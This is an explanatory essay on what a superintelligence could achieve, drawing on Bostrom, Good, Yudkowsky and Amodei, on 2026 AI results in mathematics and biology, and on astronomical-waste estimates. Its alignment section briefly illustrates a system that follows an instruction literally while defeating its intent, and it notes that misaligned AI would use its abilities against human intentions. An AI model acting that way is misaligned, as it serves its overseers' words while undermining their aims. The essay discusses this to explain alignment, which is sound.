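# Why a superintelligence could produce an unimaginably good future, and why its ability to do so does not mean it would

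## What is a superintelligence, and where does the claim about its promise come from?

A superintelligence is a mind, so far hypothetical, that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every kind of thinking. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have argued that such a mind could end disease and poverty, and many of them have also argued that it could end humanity. Both arguments start from how much a superintelligence could do. What it would do also depends on other things, chiefly its aims and who directs it.

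### The basic terms

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. He left open how it would be built (as a digital computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue) and whether it would be conscious.

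The range of a superintelligence's abilities matters as much as their level. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) ruled out Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it was clever in only one narrow domain. He also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual could, but they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and they do much worse than a single person at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation.

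A system's intelligence is distinct from its aims. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, without specifying what those ends are. An agent pursues a final aim for its own sake and an instrumental aim because it helps with something else. Bostrom's example of an instrumental aim is filling in a tax return, which hardly anyone has a drive to do, but which people do because the trouble that follows from not doing it would get in the way of things they care about. He also defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final aim.

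A machine can have motives without feelings, if "motive" just means whatever in a system determines which outcomes it works towards. The British statistician I. J. Good considered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and added that perhaps machines could feel after all.

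Alignment is the task of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend, or would want on reflection. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better make sure the purpose built into a machine is the one "which we really desire". For example, a babysitter told to keep the children quiet might give them sweets and a tablet until midnight, which follows the parent's instruction but not the parent's intention. The paper also uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of five things an AI system might match: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Towards the end of that list, it gets harder to tell whether the babysitter did well, and two parents are more likely to disagree about it.

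Researchers use the word "alignment" in ways that are not all compatible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition, under which an AI's goals, values and behaviour should be consistent with what its creators or operators intend. But it acknowledges that scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have, so much research settles for aligning behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes an even narrower definition, under which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Aligning a system then amounts to making it better at tasks, so the distinction between ability and good conduct almost disappears, but only because of how the word is defined.

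The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes an AI's abilities from its propensities, which are measurable tendencies to behave in certain ways. Its glossary treats misalignment as a propensity, so an AI is misaligned if it tends to use its abilities against human intentions, values or norms. Under the glossary's definition, the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These can conflict, so a system that faithfully serves its owner might still serve everyone else badly.

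### Measuring how strongly a system steers the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a notion that would not tempt people to picture a person inside the machine, as words like "motive" do. In a 2006 draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008, he proposed the "optimization process", a system that hits small targets in large spaces of possibility. His example is a friend who drives him to the airport in a city he does not know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that the car will end up at the airport. He would predict the same destination if the friend lived across town and every turn were different.

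Optimisation power is the strength of this steering. In a blog post of October 2008, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggested a way to put a number on it. The calculation needs two inputs: a ranking of outcomes from the system's point of view, and some way of counting the possible outcomes. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached. Divide by the total, which gives the chance of doing as well at random. Then take the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal:

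optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

A panel of ten light switches, each on or off, has 1,024 settings. Suppose a system ranks the settings by how many switches are on. Flicking the switches at random would turn all ten on about once in 1,024 tries, so a system that turns them all on has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. If it leaves one switch off, eleven settings are at least as good (the perfect one and the ten with one switch off), and the score falls to about 6.5 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of settings that are at least as good as the one achieved. *How to measure optimisation power* calculates that a one-in-a-million result takes 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because real achievements are far less likely than that to happen by chance. Someone shuffling the letters of a book would need many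 more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

The measure has limits. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can calculate it for the vast majority of real problems, and he offers it as an ideal to think with. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what exactly a million random tries would be. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes explicit that the score depends on a default distribution, meaning what one would expect to happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. A reader of the original post objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in any one domain. He reserves the word for optimisation that is efficient and works across many domains.

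The score is calculated from a ranking supplied at the start, which is the most important point for the argument about superintelligence. A system that reverses the ranking and gets every switch off also scores 10 bits. A high score means the world has ended up near the top of the system's own ranking, whether or not anyone else would rank things that way.

### Why people may underestimate intelligence

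Yudkowsky's chapter argues that most people far underestimate what much greater intelligence could do because they compare humans with each other instead of comparing species. They think of Einstein, or of a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire with an IQ of 120, and so see intelligence as one advantage among several, alongside charm, enthusiasm and musical talent. Yudkowsky replies that the brain produces those traits too, and that differences between brains explain why humans, rather than chimpanzees, run companies. On a scale from amoeba to human, the gap between the village idiot and Einstein fits inside a small dot.

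Yudkowsky also rejects the saying that brains are no match for a gun, because it took intelligence to invent guns. He makes the same point about money, which mice do not use. Humans began without impressive claws, teeth or armour, and someone watching them compete with lions and wolves would have had no reason to expect that they would one day build tanks. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is too narrow to imagine a superintelligence as a machine that is superb only at chess and abstract mathematics. It could also have superhuman skill at persuasion and long-range strategy.

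Some of what Yudkowsky credits to intelligence is due to numbers and time. No human, however clever, reached the Moon alone. It took large numbers of people and many generations of pooled knowledge. But numbers and time can't explain all of it, because mice have had both. The comparison between species also doesn't show how much power a given gain in intelligence brings. The step from ape to human brought an enormous gain in power, but another step of similar size might not.

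Yudkowsky calls the argument "symmetrical around potential good impacts and potential bad impacts", and chose his chapter's title to reflect this. People who underrate intelligence may carelessly build a dangerous machine because they think it is too weak to hurt them. They may also overlook what he thinks could be the best hope of surviving other global risks. The argument implies that there is more to gain and more to lose, but it does not make either result more likely than the other.

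### From Good's paper to the AI companies

The people who first described the promise usually attached a condition to it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012) collects early statements, including one by Good from 1959. Good wrote that once machines could design better machines, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to them, and the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In his 1962 essay, he expected medicine to make "giant strides every month" and thought that machines, if properly "motivated", could offer useful political and economic advice. He added that they would need to do so to make up for the problems their own existence had created. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

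The best-known version followed three years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opened with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Many people, including the website organism.earth, end the quotation there. In the fuller form that Gizmodo quotes, Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

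Later writers described the benefits in more detail and still treated them as conditional. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve, and listed disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering of every kind. He also held that the future might depend on the choice of the machine's top goal. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) expected a well-designed AI to help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear dangers, and thought that the values of future intelligences were at stake. The futurist Ray Kurzweil brought a more confident view to the wider public. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and something like a merger of people and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026).

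In the 2020s, the companies building AI took up the theme. In the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published an essay on the prosperity and better health that very capable AI could bring. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) went further and wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and had passed the "event horizon" at which AI begins to improve itself. Kahn (2025) reported in *Past the event horizon?* that the second claim caused heated arguments on social media. In March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Altman looked forward to intelligence "too cheap to meter", supplied as a utility like water or electricity, though he expected the abundance to disrupt measures such as GDP. The next month he compared OpenAI's policy proposals for superintelligence to the New Deal, and Fortune (2026) reported that critics called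 them a cover for "regulatory nihilism". By July he had started to think about what comes after superintelligence.

These statements deserve more skepticism than Good's. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a friendly commentary, remarks that Altman is hardly a disinterested observer and quotes him calling OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a more critical one, objects that he writes as though things will be fine, when by default they will not. Forecast dates also have a poor record, at least the early ones, since 1978 passed without a superintelligence. The deadline in Bostrom's 1998 forecast, which put superhuman AI within the first third of this century, is still some years away.

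Superintelligence looks less far-fetched than it once did. In December 2026 the strongest public AI models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics. AI also writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research, the activity Good's argument depends on. Today's AI is still not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, which requires a wide lead over humans in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The methods for giving these systems the aims their makers intend are still imperfect.

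Two separate claims recur in this history. The first is that a superintelligence could do a vast amount of good, perhaps more than anyone can now picture. The second is that its ability to do this good is not, by itself, a reason to expect that it will. People who ignore the second claim commit what Yudkowsky calls the giant cheesecake fallacy, which is to conclude that an AI will do something because it could, without considering its motive.

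## How could a superintelligence improve human life within decades?

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei tried to lay out the steps by which AI could produce large benefits and estimate when they would happen. Most accounts only list the benefits. Because Amodei runs Anthropic, he has an interest in the answer. He writes about "powerful AI", a somewhat lower bar than superintelligence, so a superintelligence could do whatever he says powerful AI could do. He assumes that everything goes right and the AI serves people well, and considers how much good it could do and how fast.

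### From fast copies to cures

Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It can do anything a remote worker can, and it can work on a task for days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

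The ability to copy a superintelligence matters as much as its intelligence. Training a human expert takes decades and produces only one. Once a company has trained a model, it needs only more computing power to run another copy. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million years' worth of human thinking in one calendar year, even if they kept human working hours. They could work on a million unrelated problems or form teams.

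Whether all this thinking would produce cures depends on how discoveries happen. Amodei, who has worked as a biologist, estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from a small number of tools and techniques, with perhaps one major one appearing each year. His examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells, reprogram them to attack cancer and return them. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. Most of these discoveries also do not depend on one another, so different teams could pursue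 them at the same time.

The rest of the forecast depends on this step, but the evidence for it is limited. A history of successes leaves out the equally clever people who pursued equally promising ideas and failed. If there were many of them, luck explains more of the record than Amodei allows. Even then, a million extra researchers could try many more ideas, which would give them more chances to get lucky.

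Amodei imagines an AI that would do a biologist's whole job. It would design experiments and direct them as a professor directs graduate students. It would also invent new instruments, which would improve the next round of experiments. He thinks sceptics who object that bad data gives bad results are picturing a program that only analyses other people's data.

Goods could become cheaper in a similar way. Rudolf and Florence, two bloggers who posted their case for optimism on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe a loop in which wealth pays for energy, energy runs more AIs, the AIs have ideas and the ideas create wealth. In the older version of the loop, people had the ideas, and Rudolf and Florence expect that version to weaken as the world's population declines. They report that life satisfaction across 142 countries has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of GDP per head. This does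 not prove that wealth makes people satisfied, but if it does, the logarithm implies that each doubling of income brings the same gain, so an extra thousand dollars does far more for a poor person than for a rich one.

Rudolf and Florence also expect wiser decisions, because everyone could have an expert adviser and because AI would make agreements easier to reach. Two countries in a dispute over land could have AIs search a vast number of possible deals and simulate a war between them. Many wars start because the two sides disagree about who would win, so a shared forecast might remove the reason to fight. But both governments would have to trust the forecast, and the one predicted to lose would have a strong reason not to.

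### The compressed 21st century

Amodei's main prediction is that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is open to a thousand years of progress in the same period, since so much work can be done in parallel. But he very much doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others.

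To predict what this would mean for patients, he asks what human scientists would achieve unaided in a century and assumes those advances would come sooner. He admits he has no rigorous method and expects to be wrong on the details.

| Area | Forecast by Amodei | What he thinks may hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural kinds | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains |
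| Cancer | Cases and deaths down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most by embryo screening, and cures for most people who already have one | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Damage already done |
| Mental illness | Cures for most, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure |
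| Lifespan | Doubled, to about 150 years | Proof of success, which may take longer than the decade |

The cancer forecast goes further than the trend behind it supports. Amodei notes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and infers that human science is on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate would fall by about 87% in 100 years, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. To meet the forecast, AI would have to achieve more than the current trend would in a century, and do it faster.

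The lifespan forecast is shakier. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei argues that another doubling would be "on trend". But much of the first doubling came from preventing early deaths, mostly of children, while the second would require slowing ageing itself. Amodei acknowledges this difference, and supports his forecast by citing drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% and turtles that live for 200 years. Those examples make it hard to argue that 75 or 100 is a natural limit for animals in general, but they are little help in estimating how long it would take to slow ageing in people. Bostrom has since weighed such gains in life expectancy against the risk of building a superintelligence.

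Amodei guesses that poorer countries could get around half of the health benefits within the same 5 to 10 years. He also describes a "dream scenario" in which their economies grow by 20% a year, bringing sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in 5 to 10 years. That growth would raise income from his figure of $2,000 a head to about $12,400 in ten years, which is close to China's level, but only to about $5,000 in five. He is less confident about poorer countries' progress than about medicine, and less confident still about politics. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours peace or democracy, since it can help both sides in any conflict and could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. AI's ability to produce these benefits therefore does not settle who would receive them.

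Amodei's more recent writing has focused on the dangers. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, proposes that AI companies slow their most advanced research. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, highlights his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Newport (2026), in *It’s Time to Investigate the AI Labs*, criticizes Amodei for listing the harms his own company's research might cause and then asking the government to slow potential competitors instead of promising to stop. In a sequel that November, Amodei called for outside testing of new models and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next, though he still opposes a general pause. His position is compatible with his 2024 essay, where he called the risks the only thing standing between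 humanity and a fundamentally positive future.

### Where more intelligence stops helping

How much a task benefits from more thinking, which Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence, depends on what else the task needs. In his example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that can run short or get in the way of progress.

Several things would limit what a superintelligence could do, starting with the speed of the outside world. Cells, for example, would grow no faster for a more intelligent experimenter. Data can also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only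 about ten days. People add constraints through laws, habits and fears, which Amodei blames for holding back nuclear power and supersonic flight. The laws of physics also set limits, such as the speed of light.

Drug development shows how much the slow parts matter. Suppose that a drug takes ten years to develop, and that AI has no effect on 80% of that time, most of which goes on waiting to see how patients do. If AI makes the remaining two years' work instantaneous, the drug still takes eight years, so the whole process is only a fifth shorter. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*:

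new time ÷ old time = (1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*

If *p* is 0.2, the answer never falls below 0.8, however large *s* becomes. Once it is close to 0.8, a more capable AI would save almost no more time, but halving the slow part would save four years.

The forecast could still be right despite this, because the time it takes to develop one drug does not determine how many drugs arrive. If AI finds ten times as many good candidates and hospitals can test them all side by side, ten times as many drugs will come out each year after an initial wait of eight years. But a window of 5 to 10 years leaves room for only one eight-year attempt and no time to learn from it, and Amodei himself thinks that success will take "a few tries". His timetable works only if a drug can get through development in about a year, which is the figure he uses.

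Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a very large trial to distinguish that benefit from chance. The number of patients needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about one twenty-fifth as many. Regulators also move faster when a drug is clearly good. They approved mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

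The vaccines were a favourable case, however, because the virus was spreading so widely that a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers soon appeared. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's, researchers have to wait longer to see who develops the disease. Late side effects also take time to appear, no matter how well a drug works.

A superintelligence could still shorten parts of this. It could pick better candidates, so that fewer trials fail, and it could design the trials and prepare the paperwork in hours. With more time, it might build cell cultures or simulations that predict human reactions well enough to replace some of the testing. It might also find a biological marker that reveals within months whether a treatment slows ageing, which Amodei guesses is what lifespan research needs most. But somebody would have to check that the marker predicts how long people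 live, and regulators would have to accept it. Checking the marker would take time that intelligence can't eliminate, at least until the simulations are good enough to trust.

### The evidence from 2026

Mathematics has already seen something like the early steps of Amodei's account. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models.

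On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the results solve the problem completely and another 27% solve special cases. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per published result, and the higher figure would pay a professor for only a month or two.

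Some of the proofs also connect distant pieces of knowledge, the skill that Amodei hoped for in biology. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a note from the mathematician Roman Sauer, who was stunned to find a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he doesn't yet know of any direct practical implications of the October results. But he has no doubt that some of the ideas will prove useful once people understand them, because progress in mathematics eventually leads to progress in science and technology.

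An example from biology is less clear-cut. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours one person works in ten years at a full-time job. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN (2026) quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

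Even if Claude deserves all the credit, the agents were searching data that other people had already collected, and in early October nobody knew what the enzymes did. Finding out takes laboratory work, and with CRISPR itself, the long delay came after scientists had found it.

Success at proofs may not carry over to medicine, because the limits Amodei lists largely don't apply to mathematics. A proof requires no cell cultures, new measurements or permission. A model can try one idea after another in seconds. Checking proofs also takes little effort. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

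A low success rate is harmless when answers are easy to check. OpenAI's model got results on about 9% of the problems it was given, and its failures on the rest used up only computing time. A medical AI with the same record would send about ten failed treatments into trials for each one that worked, and it might take years to learn which ones had worked. The year's results are therefore good evidence that many copies of a model can do expert thinking quickly and cheaply, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the ideas reach patients.

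### The sceptics and the replies to them

Even people who take AI very seriously doubt Amodei's timetable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. Two of them made a similar case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In the new essay, they complain that many AI chief executives expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck, linking to *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example.

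That is unfair to Amodei, who spends much of his essay on bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who call clinical trials the bottleneck and stop there. Like Amodei, they ask what prevents drugs from being tested by computer and how regulators should change. They disagree with him mainly about how fast institutions would adapt. The best evidence for Amodei is the COVID vaccines, which show that regulators can act within months when they have to. Kapoor and colleagues can point to self-driving cars, which meet resistance despite being safer than human drivers. Amodei replies that medicine is unusual because people generally do use a drug once it exists.

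Kapoor and colleagues also argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. This is direct evidence against assuming that skill at proofs will spread to the rest of science. But it applies only to the agents they tested, and a system that failed these tests would not be a superintelligence. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

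Cal Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that anyone is about to build a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic have no idea how to do it, that it may not be possible, and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. He regards the hope that AI will design better AI as a trope left over from the 1960s, the decade of Good's paper. A reader replied below the post that the best models had gone from under 2% on a hard reasoning test, ARC-AGI-3, to solving it completely that year. Less than a month later, OpenAI published its mathematics, including a result that Tim Santens, writing for Proofs and Prompts, had thought "complete science fiction". Newport's confidence that many key innovations are still missing looks less justified after that, but nobody has refuted him, since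 superhuman mathematics is a long way from superhuman wisdom and social skill.

Newport also makes a point that is harder to answer, which is that people could have steadily improving AI without pursuing superintelligence, since systems that study proteins or drive cars have very little to do with large language models. Amodei's favourite example of AI transforming biology is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, and he acknowledges that it is a narrow tool. His answer is that a narrow tool speeds up one step of research, while the compressed century needs something that can speed up all of them. Even so, narrow tools may deliver a good part of the hoped-for benefits, and whatever they can deliver does not count in favour of building a superintelligence.

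*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter from Stellenbosch University (2025), argues that there is no single scale of intelligence on which more is always better, because caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees are clever in different ways that suit their lives. A mind supreme in every respect might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing time that its answer to climate change came too late. A more limited mind might lack the ability that the problem required. Amodei's definition avoids most of these difficulties because it specifies particular skills in particular fields. The worry about time also looks less pressing now that three hours of computing can settle an open problem.

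The chapter is more convincing about the problems that people want solved, such as poverty and climate change. These persist partly because solving them would require huge numbers of people and governments to act against their short-term interests. There may be no solution that works, is morally acceptable to everyone and arrives in time. Amodei concedes part of this when he says he is less sure about economies than about technology.

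Technology can reduce how much cooperation is needed to solve a problem. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment every time they catch it. A vaccine that worked after one dose would make eradication far simpler, and releasing mosquitoes that cannot carry the disease would take only a few central decisions. If clean energy became cheaper than coal everywhere, countries could switch without giving anything up. But neither inventions nor clever negotiators would help much when one side gains from the problem, as in many wars.

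The chapter mainly argues against speeding up AI now, despite the harm to the climate, in the hope that a superintelligence will repair the damage. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who favours committing fully to data centres because he thinks the world will miss its climate goals anyway. The chapter is persuasive on this point, since the plan accepts certain emissions in exchange for an uncertain repair. But it also concludes that failure is much more likely than success because there is no good evidence that superintelligence would solve such problems, when a lack of evidence only leaves the odds unknown. A system that cured most cancers would also be very valuable, even if it did nothing for the climate.

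## How good could the far future be, and why call it unimaginable?

Amodei's forecast covers about ten years and the people alive to see them. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered a far longer period. He asked how many people could live good lives if very advanced technology let humanity's descendants settle other stars, and how many of those lives would be lost with each second of delay. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy, so a later start leaves less energy to support people. The essay is about advanced technology in general, but a superintelligence could make that technology possible.

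### Counting the possible lives

Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes it contains about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. He makes one estimate for biological people and another for simulated people, whose minds would run on computers.

| | Biological people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| What each star could support | 10¹⁰ people | 10⁴² computing operations a second |
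| What each mind needs | Already included above | 10¹⁷ operations a second |
| People alive at once | 10¹³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²³ | 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | About 3 × 10¹³ | About 3 × 10²⁸ |

The last row follows if a life lasts a century, or about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds. A supercluster with room for 10²³ people would then have 10²³ lives every hundred years, or about 30 trillion a second. Bostrom rounds these figures to "over" 10¹³ lives a second for biological people and about 10²⁹ for simulated ones. Roughly 100 billion people have ever been born, so even counting only biological people, each second of delay loses about 300 times that many lives.

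He also mentions Milan Ćirković's much higher figure of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century of delay. He prefers his own because Ćirković's assumes that people could use all the wasted energy, which no known technology comes close to allowing.

Some of Bostrom's assumptions are about quantities. Ten billion people around an average star would probably need huge artificial habitats, since most stars are dimmer than the Sun. The computing figure relies on a design for a planet-sized computer built with molecular nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things atom by atom. The figure for the brain's processing power is a rough estimate from the literature, and Bostrom thinks that simulating a person's surroundings would take little extra computing power. Errors in these quantities hardly matter, because even if the biological estimate is a million times too high, each second of delay still means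 30 million fewer lives.

Other assumptions are all or nothing. If nobody can ever travel between stars, the supercluster is out of reach and almost the whole sum disappears. If a simulated brain has no experiences, the right-hand column contains no people. Bostrom also has to assume that no other civilisation reaches the supercluster first, which is why he leaves out more distant galaxies. Finally, the lives must be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption because most people think that even present lives usually are, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. Whether it would provide them depends on its aims.

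A billion years of full settlement would contain ten million centuries, for a total of 10³⁰ biological lives. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, writers who use Bostrom's phrase usually mean the loss of this total through extinction or a settlement that goes wrong, rather than the loss caused by delay. Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed.

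### What "unimaginable" adds

A supercluster full of people living much as they do today would be enormous, but each life in it would be familiar. Calling the future "unimaginable" adds the claim that the lives themselves could be good in ways nobody can now describe.

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) tries to convey this through a fictional letter to the reader from a possible future self. The future self asks readers to recall the best moment of their lives, then says that moment resembles his own life about as much as the word "sun" in yellow ink resembles the sun. "What I have is not more of what you have," he writes. He calls for ending ageing and disease, expanding the mind, and raising well-being far beyond its present range. People might eventually move their minds out of their bodies into something more durable.

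The best argument in the letter is that people may lack the "ears" for many good things, just as someone unable to hear music would have no idea what was missing. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom similarly notes that chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions, philosophy or friendships, and that humans may be just as badly placed to understand a radically enhanced mind.

The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that such experiences are possible, since it would be a strange coincidence if the human brain had already reached every kind worth having. It is weaker evidence that they would be good. Human minds brought symphonies and mathematics, but also humiliation and the dread of death, which a chimpanzee presumably cannot imagine either, and new kinds of mind might suffer in new ways too. The letter-writer partly admits this when he warns that "fools will build fools' paradises"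 and advises readers to wait until they have the wisdom to do it properly.

It is also hard to call a future better when nobody can say what it is. Bostrom answers that the change can be gradual, like a baby growing into an adult, so each generation need only judge the next step. But if curiosity and chance decide which new tastes people acquire, the result after many steps may owe more to luck than to anything people value now. Readers of Yudkowsky's essays have argued over this, and one reply compares present values to a short formula for pi. The formula determines pi's ten-thousandth digit, even though the person who wrote it down may have no idea what that digit is. Present values might likewise determine what counts as a good future in far more detail than anyone can picture. Whether human values are as definite as a formula is an open question.

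### Fun theory

Yudkowsky approached the problem by asking what people would do all day. *Fun Theory*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the subject as the study of how to make a future society fun to live in, including whether people would ever run out of fun. Fun theory is partly a response to George Orwell's complaint that no author has described a utopia where anyone would want to live, and partly a response to people who think the prospect of endless boredom is a decisive argument against longer lives.

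Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) tells authors to picture an ordinary day long after the novelty of the good news has worn off. Never having to work again sounds wonderful to an exhausted peasant, but perhaps less so two months later. Making a video game easier doesn't always make it better, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of a life. He would remove drudgery to make room for better challenges. People would need a steady supply of new things to learn, and their intelligence should grow fast enough to keep up with their experience. A cleverer mind gets bored sooner, but it can take on problems it couldn't understand before.

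Several of the laws restrict what a superintelligence should do for people, so by this account a machine that gave people everything they asked for could make a poor utopia. People's lives should get better over time through their own strength, which couldn't happen if machines did everything at the press of a button. People should also not have to compete with vastly superior minds, because few enjoy being overshadowed. Yudkowsky would prefer stable rules that apply to everyone over a powerful being that arranges each person's life. He is wary of altering minds and emotions, and recommends changing the environment first.

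Yudkowsky also expects a better future to be upsetting. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), he imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the present. Yudkowsky thinks Franklin would agree that life had improved, but would find some of the improvements disgusting and frightening. As an exercise, Yudkowsky invented a world meant to offend his own beliefs. In it, discussing science in public is as rude as giving away the end of a film, so that everyone can have the pleasure of discovery. He was alarmed when he began to find this world attractive.

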